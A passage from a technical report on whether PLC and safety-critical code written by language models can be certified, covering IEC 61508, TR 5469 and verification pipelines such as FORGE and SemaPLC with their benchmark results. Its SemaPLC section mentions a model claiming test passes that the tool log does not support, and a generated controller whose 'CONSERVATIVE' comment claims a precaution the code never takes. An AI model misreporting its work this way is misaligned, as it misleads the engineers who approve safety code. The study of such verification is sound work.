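Germinario and colleagues considered certification too long and expensive and had no plans to pursue it. Instead, they generate test cases and formal properties from the same matrix. A formal property is a statement such as "whenever the level is high, the pump's power is off", and CERN's program PLCverif checks whether the ladder logic can violate it. The check catches a faulty translation unless the same fault affects the properties. For example, if shared code misread N as X, the program and the property would be wrong in the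 same way, and the program would pass the check.

IEC 61511 does not explicitly mention code generators. Germinario and colleagues instead cite the IEC 61508 clause on tools, which accepts a generator if it makes errors less likely. They report that most manufacturers of safety controllers used to block imports of safety programs from outside tools. Siemens now allows such imports, with restrictions, and compiles the files as safety programs. CERN imports its generator's output this way, but a language model can also write such a file.

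### A language model as the generator

To qualify a language model the way Ansys qualified SCADE, a company would have to show that the model's behaviour is fixed and documented. It could do part of this by freezing the model. This means keeping one copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and running it on fixed hardware with fixed settings, set to always output the most likely next word. The same prompt should then give the same program. This is harder to ensure with a model in a vendor's cloud, because the service may group requests from different customers, which changes the rounding in the calculations and occasionally a word in the output.

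Scade has a limited set of constructs, so its supplier can document how each one translates into C and test them alone and in combination. Nobody can do this for plain English, even if the model's behaviour is repeatable. A frozen model that handles "stop the pump above 80 percent" correctly in a thousand tests may still go wrong when an engineer writes "don't let it go past 80". The company could make testing more meaningful by limiting prompts to a fixed template, but at some point the template becomes a specification language that a rule-based generator could translate.

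The supplier of a qualified generator lists the generator's known faults so that users can avoid the constructs that trigger them. The company could keep a similar list for its model if it froze the model, because the faults would no longer change with each release. If the list recorded that the model tends to drop a `NOT` or add a timeout that was not specified, reviewers could look for those errors, but nobody could say how complete the list was.

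Freezing the model meets the version control requirement better than it meets the others. A company with its own copy of the weights can archive them with the prompts, settings and surrounding software. If an agent looks up project files, the company also needs to archive those files as the agent read them. A customer using a hosted model depends on the vendor to keep the old version available for the life of the plant, which may be decades. Each replacement model would need a new justification under IEC 61508.

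Freezing the language model doesn't affect traceability to requirements, which depends on the output. SCADE links its source model to the code mechanically as it translates. A language model can add a comment such as "implements requirement 12", but the comment is generated too, like the code, and may be wrong. Someone has to check the link, and after that it doesn't matter how the language model produced it.

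A frozen model could therefore meet the requirement for version control and part of the requirement for fixed behaviour, but there would still be no specification to test it against. Any model that takes free-form requests is thus unlikely to qualify as a T3 generator. The same objection applies to human programmers, whose output varies and who come with no list of known faults. The standards address this by requiring programmers to be competent and their work to be reviewed and tested. Whether generated code can be certified depends largely on whether those measures work equally well when a model writes the code.

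### The dispute over certification

The "quick answer" from Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, was that code "developed" by a language model could not satisfy DO-178C, IEC 61508 or the car industry's ISO 26262. Ladkin (2025) gave this answer in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to the System Safety mailing list replying to a member who had called the replacement of ordinary code by language models "inexorable". Ladkin argued that Part 3 of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and that a model might hallucinate that it had met them, but no person would take the claim seriously. To Ladkin's knowledge, none of these standards provides for such code.

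The argument is strong against a company that submits code and paperwork written by a model, but weaker if engineers write the safety requirements, run the reviews and keep the records, and use the model only for coding. The lack of special provisions also isn't a ban, because the clause on tools covers any program that contributes to the code.

Others hold that thorough verification can make it irrelevant who wrote the code. AdaCore takes this view in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a post headed "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". The post promotes a product in which AI writes the code and a proof tool checks it, using SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for such proofs. AdaCore sells compilers and proof tools for Ada, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its commercial interest. If a proof shows that the pump can never run while the float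 switch is tripped, it holds whether an engineer, SCADE or a language model wrote the program.

This position is limited by what people choose to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a software verification company, welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs but warn that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions. A proof about the float switch does not cover a level threshold that nobody thought to include.

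If a proof covers a property, it matters little who or what wrote the program. For anything the proofs don't cover, the assessor still has to judge how the team developed the program, and Ladkin's objection applies.

### Formal evidence for generated code: FORGE

In June 2026, Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested a system called FORGE that verifies the output of an untrusted code generator. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a controller in Java from a list of requirements. FORGE converts the code into mathematical models and passes them to three verification programs. Dafny checks each change of operating mode against a contract, a statement of what must be true before and after the change. FDR4 searches for states in which the controller gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that every mode has a way to continue and that certain conditions always hold. When a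 check fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction for the language model, which corrects the code and tries again.

The prompts restrict the AI model to a small part of Java to make the conversion possible. For instance, each controller must choose its next action through nested `if` statements, first by operating mode and then by priority. The developer never has to read the mathematical models.

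The team used three published designs: a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The designs had 23, 51 and 81 requirements, and the generated programs were between 221 and 618 lines long.

| Experiment | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 0 of 30 |
| Repeated attempts, feedback from compilation and conversion only | 0 of 15 |
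| Repeated attempts, feedback from the three verifiers as well | 15 of 15 |

With full feedback, every run succeeded within two or three attempts, and the automatic processing took less than 15 minutes per run, not counting the model's writing time. In the second experiment, six of the 15 final programs were rejected only by Dafny, and two only by Isabelle. If either verifier had been left out, FORGE would have reported some failing programs as verified.

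The zero in the first row partly reflects faults that were not dangerous. Eleven of the 30 programs did not compile, including all ten for the chemical robot. All ten for the ground robot compiled, but clashed with the reserved word `clock`. In another case, Isabelle rejected a mode in which the chemical robot had finished its mission and had nothing left to do. Wei and colleagues describe this behaviour as benign, and the correction only added an idle step so that the proof would succeed. The experiment shows that feedback helps a model satisfy the verifiers, but it does not measure how many hazardous faults the verifiers remove.

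An early version of FORGE also showed how a formal check can pass without checking anything. It gave Dafny and Isabelle conditions that were just "true", which both tools could confirm for any program. The team replaced these conditions and added an audit that looks for empty ones. An approver who sees "0 errors" in a proof report needs to know that someone has checked for empty conditions.

Another weakness is that FORGE derives the contracts from the generated Java, so they expose contradictions within the program more easily than departures from the requirements. If the model had written the petrol tank's faulty limit of 900 into the code, the contract would most likely contain 900 as well, and the proof would succeed. FORGE also compares the list of requirements with the code, but Wei and colleagues note that this finds missing implementations, not incorrect ones.

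The verification chain also needs evidence that it works correctly. Its conversion scripts run to about 9,000 lines, many times the length of the programs they check, and no one has proved that the mathematical models are equivalent to the Java code. A mistake in a script could hide an error, and tools that can fail in this way are classed as T2. The team leaves qualifying the chain to future work and wants engineers to review its evidence until then. Wei and colleagues say explicitly that the result is not a certification, which would also require validated requirements, independent assessment and records of the process.

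None of the three designs was a PLC program or came from a utility. The team lists a mine pump controller, a standard test problem much closer to the water tank, as one case that could show whether the method works beyond robots. FORGE also handles only Java, a general-purpose language, so a process plant using it for a safety function would have to follow the stricter rules of IEC 61508 Part 3.

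### TR 5469 and TS 22440

In January 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The technical report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. It gives information and examples but sets no binding requirements.

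The report classifies AI by its use and by how well existing safety methods apply to it. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, usage level A covers AI in the running safety system, and level B covers AI used only during its development. Level B1 applies if the finished function can make decisions automatically, and B2 if it cannot. A model that writes the petrol tank's trip program would fall under B1, because the trip cuts the power without human approval.

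The second grading uses the same three classes as the draft of IEC 61508. Class II needs methods beyond the existing standards, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report came out. The Bureau of Indian Standards text puts deep-learning models in class II or III. On a strict reading, there is therefore no accepted way to use a class III coding model in a safety project, even if the model never runs in the plant. A company could argue for class II by treating proofs and tests of the generated code as the additional methods, but the report doesn't settle the point. Its long annex on applying IEC 61508 Part 3 covers AI components, not ordinary programs written by an AI.

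The levels also fit ordinary control software poorly. Level B covers only the development of safety systems, so it leaves out a model that writes the program for filling the tank. The nearest match is level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report's example is AI that changes how often the safety function has to act, as a faulty filling program would.

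While the report was still a draft, two specialists at a German occupational safety institute criticised the scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on safety standards. They noted that the draft treated AI used in development as less critical than AI inside a safety function, without considering the risk of the whole system. They also objected that the technology classes depend only on whether safety standards can be applied, when those standards had hardly begun to address AI.

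ISO and IEC are now turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The 2024 scope did not include verification, so the specification could also cover models that write tests or proofs. It was still in preparation in spring 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on April 11.

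Ladkin describes the work on TS 22440 as mainly about enclosing neural networks safely within critical systems. If the final text keeps that emphasis, companies using coding models may get more practical help from the new annex on tools in the next edition of IEC 61508 Part 3.

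## What automated checks can show before an engineer looks

A company that cannot qualify a language model as a trusted generator has to check the model's code, and programs can do much of that checking before an engineer opens the file. Pipelines of this kind for PLCs go back to LLM4PLC, a 2024 research system in which a language model writes Structured Text and a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker examine it. The language model uses their error messages to try again, with an engineer guiding the process. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that passed from 47 to 72 percent. A later system, Agents4PLC, divides the work among agents that look up documentation, plan, write code, debug and validate. Newer systems also run the program, and in 2026 several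 research teams measured how many faults get past the checks.

The water tank program from the first section shows how the checks differ. If the three float switch lines are above the level comparison instead of below it, the tank overflows when the level sensor sticks at 25 percent.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass means | Result for the misplaced lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The program | It obeys the rules of the language | Passes |
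| Static analysis | The program and a list of coding rules | Its text breaks none of the rules | Passes, unless a rule forbids setting an output in several places, which would also reject the correct version |
| Model checking | The program and formal properties | No sequence of inputs can violate the properties | Fails if someone has written a property about the float switch |
| Execution with forced inputs | The program, input values and expected outputs | The outputs were right in the cases tried | Fails if a test combines a low level reading with a tripped float switch |
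| Simulation with a plant model | The program and a model of the equipment | The simulated plant worked in the conditions tried | Fails if one of the conditions is a stuck level sensor |

### Compilation

A compiler checks syntax, data types and variable names, and translates the program into code that a processor can run. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a program that compiles is still wrong. Its benchmark, CycleBench, has 301 Structured Text tasks, each with a written requirement, a hidden reference program and a set of test inputs. The team ran each generated program and its reference on the same inputs and compared all outputs after every PLC cycle. Across eight language models and four code-generation methods, 84 percent of attempts compiled, but only 72 percent matched the reference throughout. About one in seven programs that compiled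 was therefore wrong.

The gap between compiling and behaving correctly was wider for tasks with longer reference programs. Among programs that a model wrote in a single attempt, the share that behaved correctly was only 4 percentage points below the share that compiled when the reference had up to 20 lines. When the reference had more than 80 lines, 73 percent compiled and 49 percent behaved correctly, so about a third of the compiled programs were wrong. Programs for real plants are usually much longer than 80 lines.

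A failed compilation doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. The open-source compiler MATIEC rejected 31 of 100 reference programs that Kim, Lee and colleagues had written for a different benchmark in *PLCWorld* (2026). The rejected programs used a type-conversion notation that MATIEC doesn't accept, or mixed number types in ways it doesn't allow. PLC makers have their own dialects of Structured Text, so the compiler for the plant's own controller gives the relevant result.

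### Static analysis

Static analysis checks a program's code against a set of rules without running it. The rules are usually general, such as a ban on dividing by a value that could be zero, so nobody has to write new ones for each plant.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated audit of 174 controllers that a language model had written for a simulated steel rolling mill. The controllers were short Python programs rather than PLC code. The audit combined proofs, random tests and 29 checks of each program's structure with an interval analysis, which works out the range of values each output can take. It typically took 0.05 seconds per controller. None of the controllers had an error-level finding.

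The warnings were a poor guide to quality. Better controllers had slightly more warnings because they were longer and broke more of the rules. The best controller also had a branch, marked "CONSERVATIVE" in a comment, that could never run because an earlier line handled every case it was meant for. A reviewer who trusted the comment would have thought the program took a precaution that it didn't.

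Some static checks look for elements that a correct solution needs, such as a required function call or a particular constant. A program can pass these checks and still use a required constant at the wrong moment. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, wrote 502 such checks for 65 control tasks and also ran the programs. Of the three older systems they compared, LLM4PLC scored highest on the static checks, with 76 out of 100, and lowest on behaviour, with 22.

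### Model checking

A model checker translates the program into a mathematical model and searches the states it can reach for one that violates a given property. For the water tank, the property could be "at the end of every cycle, if the float switch has tripped, the pump is off". With the misplaced lines, the checker would return a counterexample in which the level is 25 percent, the float switch has tripped and the pump is on. A tester might never try that combination, because a quarter-full tank can't have water at its rim. The model checker covers it because it normally lets the inputs take any values.

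A pass is much stronger than a set of successful tests, but it covers only the properties someone has written and the code the tool can translate. Timers are a weak point. Tu and colleagues ran PLCverif, CERN's checking program, on 1,293 generated programs. It gave a definite answer for 76 percent of the properties in programs with neither timers nor decimal numbers. For the 32 programs with timers, all 174 properties had inconclusive results, mostly because PLCverif could not translate the code or didn't support the pattern.

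Control software uses many timers, for example to stop a pump from restarting too soon or to ignore a brief spike in pressure. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), a newer tool reproduces the behaviour of timers and counters cycle by cycle. Its developers present it in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) as a successor to PLCverif. Until such tools are in general use, an approver needs to see the inconclusive results as well as the violations, because a report with "no violations found" could describe a program whose timers nobody has checked.

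The properties can also be wrong. Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark. The engineers found defects in 43, and after further review the team revised 53, almost half of the tasks. Some properties contained wrong constants or thresholds that the requirement didn't support. Others contradicted each other or were tautologies, which every program satisfies. A company that has a language model write properties for its own plant has no reason to expect better ones without a similar audit.

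Correct properties can still leave out an essential requirement. The one-line program `PumpRun := FALSE;` satisfies the float switch property but never fills the tank. Siboni and colleagues found a subtler case in the rolling mill. They had proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers, including that the mill never rolls the steel thinner than its target, but the controller with the highest score in the original search still got stuck in 5 of 42 new scenarios.

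In one of them, the target thickness was 2 millimetres and the steel had reached 5.400015, leaving 3.400015 to remove. The controller had a rule for finishing the job, but it applied only when the remainder was no more than 3.4 millimetres, the most the mill could take off in one pass. The controller instead requested a reduction of 0.5 millimetres, which the simulated mill ignored because the minimum was 1 millimetre. Since the thickness hadn't changed, the controller repeated the request until the simulation ended. All three safety properties held throughout. Siboni and colleagues note that one more property would have exposed the fault. It would require the controller to request at least 1 millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the mill can remove it.

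Their own checker also had a bug. When it couldn't translate some code, it kept an outdated value and continued, so it "proved" for 63 controllers that the mill would never take off less from a thicker slab, other things being equal. After the team fixed the bug, the checker could not prove this for any controller, and random tests found 13 that violated it.

### Execution with forced inputs

A test runs the program on a controller or simulator, sets its inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This works for any code that compiles, including code with timers. A pass shows only that the outputs were as expected for the input sequences tested, at the moments the test checked them.

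Chen and colleagues give the example of a shift register, which stores four bits and moves each one place along at every pulse. A conveyor program could use it to remember which positions hold a product. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the assignments in the following order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The first line overwrites the old value of `Q0` before the second line can pass it on, so all four places receive the new bit at once. With 1111 in the register and a new bit of 0, the result should be 0111, but the program produced 0000. Two cycles later, a reset cleared everything to zero in both the generated program and the reference, so their final outputs agreed. Reversing the order of the four lines fixes the fault.

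The team then measured how many of 157 programs with wrong behaviour would have passed a test that checked fewer cycles. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them. Checking every fifth cycle would have missed 34 (22 percent) in the team's main comparison, and between 12 and 28 percent depending on the starting cycle. PLC cycles typically last milliseconds, so an engineer watching the outputs on a screen sees far fewer than one in five, yet a wrong output that lasts two cycles may still trip a breaker.

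The largest group of faults, 27 percent, involved how the program updated its outputs. Errors in arithmetic or at limits made up 22 percent. Another 16 percent involved timing or the order of calls, such as calling a function block before setting its inputs, so it used values from the previous cycle. All these programs compiled and ran to the end.

Someone also has to decide what the correct outputs are. In CycleBench they come from the reference program, but a company that asks a model for new code has no such reference. Chen and colleagues therefore had the model write tests in a separate conversation before it wrote any code. The model then wrote five programs and used the compiler's messages to repair those that didn't compile, and the researchers' method selected the program that did best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 percent. But if the model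 misunderstands the requirement in both conversations, a wrong program can pass the tests.

### SemaPLC: keeping the results attached to the code

An agent that tests and repairs its own code creates a further problem, because a test result may belong to an earlier version. Tu and colleagues addressed this in SemaPLC, which the Chinese appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA developed and presented in August 2026. SemaPLC surrounds a language model with a control program that decides when the work is finished:

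1. The model reads the project's variables, function blocks and conventions, and writes the requested code.
2. SemaPLC runs every required check that has no current result. The checks are a review against the specification, compilation, and a test with forced inputs.
3. It compares each reported result with the log of the tools. If the model claims a pass that the log doesn't support, the result becomes "unchecked".
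4. If every check meets its criterion, SemaPLC delivers the code along with the results.
5. Otherwise, the model revises the code on the basis of the failed checks. Each check may prompt at most two repairs, and changing the code doesn't reset the count.
6. If the code has changed, SemaPLC cancels all earlier results, including the passes, and returns to step 2.

If SemaPLC runs out of repair attempts or budget, it reports the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks. It cancels every result after any edit, so nobody has to rely on the model's assessment of what the edit affects, although this may seem wasteful when the edit is small. Without this rule, an edit such as moving three lines in the tank program would look harmless.

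Before delivery, SemaPLC also compares the file's hash, a digital fingerprint, with that of the last version that compiled. The test with forced inputs runs on a separate copy because it needs extra access to the variables. SemaPLC therefore checks that no test addresses remain in the delivered file and that the test appears in the log. An approver can then be confident that the results belong to this program. However, they may be weak evidence that the program meets its specification, because the model itself reviews it against the specification, using a checklist from the developers, and chooses the test scenarios.

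Tu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a control task from a coking refinery. If the flow is low, the program must use a setpoint (a target value for the controller) of 500. If the flow transmitter is faulty, it must use 2500, and the fault takes priority when both conditions hold. LLM4PLC and another older system, AutoPLC, produced programs that did not compile. The program from Agents4PLC compiled, and in simplified form it worked like this:

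```
IF TransmitterFault THEN
    Setpoint := 2500.0;
END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN
    Setpoint := 500.0;
END_IF;
```

When both conditions are true, the second assignment overwrites the first, as in the tank program with the misplaced lines. SemaPLC's first version also compiled, but it passed the same fixed value to the control block in both situations.

| Condition | Required setpoint | Program from Agents4PLC | First version from SemaPLC |
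|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow only | 500 | 500 | 2500 (wrong) |
| Transmitter fault only | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 |
| Both | 2500 | 500 (wrong) | 2500 |

SemaPLC forced the low-flow condition, observed 2500 instead of 500, and returned the mismatch to the model. The model changed the value passed to the control block for low flow. SemaPLC then repeated the compilation and the tests, and the new version produced the required values for low flow and for a transmitter fault. Tu and colleagues did not run the program from Agents4PLC but inferred its fault from the code. Each of the two faulty programs is wrong in only one row of the table. The program from Agents4PLC would have passed the low-flow test that exposed SemaPLC's mistake, while a test with both conditions would have exposed the fault in the Agents4PLC program but missed SemaPLC's.

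#### How well it worked

On the 117 repaired tasks, which ask for single program blocks, SemaPLC passed 72.6 percent on average across seven language models. Agents4PLC passed 63.9 percent, and the same models without SemaPLC's tools and instructions passed 55.3 percent. A program passes if a separate model checker confirms at least 80 percent of its properties. Each task has about five properties, so a program could pass while violating one, possibly the float switch property. Inconclusive results count as failures, so a correct program can also fail if its timers make the check inconclusive.

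Tasks involving whole projects were harder. In each of 65 tasks, the model had to write one section of a plant's program and fit it into an existing project. Tu and colleagues ran the result and a hidden reference program through up to six scenarios, then scored the result by the share of outputs whose recorded values matched exactly. A program that did not compile or run scored zero. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, against 31.4 for the best older system. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven models in these tests, SemaPLC's lead was only 1.8 points, with 65.4 against 63.6 for Agents4PLC.

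The team also added the checks one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first column of figures below is for code the model wrote without any of the checks.

| Result for the outputs | No checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Program did not build or run | 33.4% | 3.3% |
| Output missing | 41.3% | 18.2% |
| Wrong value in normal operation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Wrong value with an input beyond its limit | 1.2% | 17.3% |
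| Correct | 23.1% | 54.1% |

When an input was beyond its limit, the share of outputs with a wrong value rose from 1.2 to 17.3 percent after the repairs. Tu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the code got worse, because a program that doesn't run can't produce a wrong value. That explains only part of the rise, since the wrong share also grew among outputs that had a value, from about 8 to 31 percent. Presumably the programs that needed repairs were for harder tasks, and many still had errors in their logic once they could run.

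The checks change the kind of faults an approver sees. Without them, three-quarters of the outputs were missing, which any engineer would notice. After the checks, most of the remaining faults either left an output unconnected or gave a wrong value when a measurement was out of range, which is when operators most need the program to be right. The score excludes outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults, so it doesn't measure whether an alarm would sound.

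Chen and colleagues tested how reliable SemaPLC's own verdicts are. They rebuilt it with GPT-4o and ran it on their 301 tasks. SemaPLC accepted 75 programs, 69 of which matched the reference in every cycle. It also rejected 42 correct programs. On these mostly small tasks, about one in twelve acceptances was wrong, and many of the rejections would have wasted an engineer's time.

KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software, and Tu and colleagues cite internal reports of a 45 percent average reduction in development time. Engineers still test the program in the plant before it goes into operation.

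### Simulation with a plant model

In a test with forced inputs, the tester sets the tank level to 25 percent, and it stays there even if the program turns on the pump to fill the tank. A plant model closes the loop by calculating how the equipment responds to the program's outputs and feeding new sensor readings back to the program.

Kim and colleagues show why this matters with a gripper that lifts a workpiece. The generated program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper takes longer than usual to close, the lift rises without the workpiece. A waterworks program would have the same flaw if it opened a valve, waited ten seconds and started the pump without checking that the valve was open.

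PLCWorld, which Kim and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 100 tasks for moving equipment and handling materials. Each task comes with several operating conditions, such as a slow gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment or space. The benchmark records separately whether the equipment finished the job and whether it broke a safety rule, for example by moving when an interlock should have held it.

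The team tested the benchmark before using it. Their reference programs completed all 473 cases without a safety violation, and each of 542 deliberately faulty programs triggered the rule it was meant to break. GPT-5.5 then wrote three programs per task, without tools or a chance to revise them.

| Difficulty | Cases completed | Safety violations, motion control | Safety violations, material handling |
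|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 84.1% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Hard | 24.5% | 65.1% | 32.2% |

Before the simulation, PLCWorld checks whether a program has valid syntax and the right inputs and outputs. In 1,393 of the 1,419 cases for GPT-5.5, the program passed this check. In 520 of those, or 37 percent, it failed the task, broke a safety rule or both. In 16 of the 520, it completed the task but broke a safety rule, so an engineer who checked only whether the workpiece arrived would have approved it.

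Pipelines with more checks did not consistently improve results. Kim and colleagues adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC to their tasks, with GPT-5.5 writing the code in each. The share of completed cases ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 2 points higher than with a single direct attempt, and each difference could have been due to chance. SemaPLC's own checks passed the programs for 89 of the 100 tasks. In the simulation, those programs completed 58 percent of their cases and broke a safety rule in 20 percent of them.

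That is far below the 69 out of 75 in the test by Chen and colleagues. The two tests used different language models and different adaptations of SemaPLC, but they also measured different things. CycleBench tests whether a program's outputs match a reference for given inputs, and most of its tasks are small. PLCWorld tests whether the outputs make the equipment do its job, which depends on how long a gripper takes to close and what else is using the conveyor.

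#### A misread sensor

One controller in PLCWorld passed every property that Agents4PLC had generated for it but could not complete its task, which was to make a gripper release a workpiece onto a receiver. In the task description, the sensor signal X22 confirms that the receiver has the workpiece. The language model misinterpreted X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and wrote a program that opens the gripper only when X22 is true.

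In the simulated plant, X22 could become true only after the gripper had opened, but the program would not open the gripper until X22 was true. The gripper therefore stayed closed for all 1,600 cycles in each of the three operating conditions.

The generated properties contained the same misreading. One of them required X22 to be true whenever the program opened the gripper before completion, and the program satisfied it. The model checker had no model of the plant and let X22 take any value at any time, so it could not detect that the signal would never come. Only someone who compared the property with the task description could see the mistake.

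Agents4PLC verified all the properties for 11 of the 100 tasks and ran out of time on 69. The 11 verified programs completed 37 of their 40 cases, and none broke a safety rule. All three failures came from the controller with the misread sensor. The programs for the 69 timed-out tasks completed only 42 percent of their cases. This is encouraging for model checking, but simple programs are both easier to verify and more likely to work, so the comparison doesn't show how much verification contributed.

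#### The limits of the simulation

Kim and colleagues have not compared their plant models with measurements from real equipment, and the models leave out contact forces and deformation. The tasks come from manufacturing, so a water company would need a model of its own pumps, pipes and tanks. If the level sensor never sticks in that model, the code with the misplaced float switch lines would pass the check.

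The success rates will go out of date sooner than the method. Besides GPT-5.5, the benchmark covered models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 have since appeared and may do considerably better on the hard tasks. A better AI model makes fewer mistakes, but the checks still can't show how its code handles a stuck sensor if the plant model doesn't simulate one.

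### Proof on a large scale

Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the labor it required. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*).

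Nobody can read a proof of 180 million lines, but a separate program, the proof checker, can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because if the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

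The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Each test enters a library at a particular point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these entry points that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whereas random testing covers only the inputs it tries.

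The proofs apply to the compiled program, so the compiler cannot introduce an error after the check. This would be an advantage for PLCs, where most checking tools work on the source code, which is not what the controller runs. But the proofs assume a mathematical model of RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system. If the model differs from the real machine, the proof checker won't detect the difference, because it checks only the reasoning. The rolling mill audit failed because of this kind of mismatch, when the tool that translated the controllers into mathematics kept an outdated value. The proofs also cover only the library entry points that the tests use, so they guarantee nothing about a program that uses the library in another way.

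For control software, the larger limit is that someone has to specify the property to be proved. A crash is much the same in every library, so Anthropic and Theorem could prove the absence of crashes without describing what each library is for. A proof that a PLC program won't crash would also be useful, but proving that a tank won't overflow requires someone who knows the tank to write down the level at which it overflows.

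## How much testing can prove, and why separate checks share mistakes

Companies rely largely on tests for any software behavior that nobody has proved correct. A long run without a failure is evidence that failures are rare, and a formula gives how long the run must be to support a given failure rate. For the strictest rates, the run would take thousands of years. Companies therefore combine tests with reviews and other checks, expecting each to catch what the others miss. This is less effective if the checks tend to miss the same faults, which can happen when one language model writes the program, its tests and its safety documents.

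### How long a program must run without failing

Suppose a program has λ dangerous failures per hour on average, at a constant rate. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). When this probability is 5 percent, a program that bad would rarely survive the test, so engineers who see it survive can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below λ. Writing α for the 5 percent and solving for T gives:

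```
e^(−λT) = α
T = −ln(α) / λ
```

To show with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that a program has at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, testers must run it for −ln(α)/10⁻⁷, or about 30 million hours, without a dangerous failure. That would take about 3,400 years on one controller, or 34 years on a hundred identical controllers tested in parallel.

For a safety function that acts on demand, the number of demands replaces the hours. If the function fails on a fraction p of demands, it survives n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so n is roughly −ln(α)/p. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both cases for two levels of confidence:

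| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | Failure-free test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |

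The petrol tank's trip is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 500, and showing by test that it meets this limit takes about 1,500 demands without a failure. A real demand comes once every ten years, so waiting for 1,500 of them would take 15,000 years. A simulator that runs one demand a minute would finish in 25 hours.

The calculation assumes that each situation comes up as often in the test as it does in the plant. Raising the level in the same way 1,500 times tests only one situation. If the trip program goes wrong only when a sensor fails during a restart, the test has to include such restarts as often as they occur in the plant, and someone has to know how often that is.

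### The case against measuring the strictest failure rates

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot show that the most critical software meets its reliability targets. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, testing a single copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

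Each repair made during testing improves the program less than the one before, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident a person with no prior opinion of a program should be after seeing it run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so one year without failure gives even odds of a second. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to see a billion such hours first, or start with strong confidence in the program.

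### What can stand in for test time

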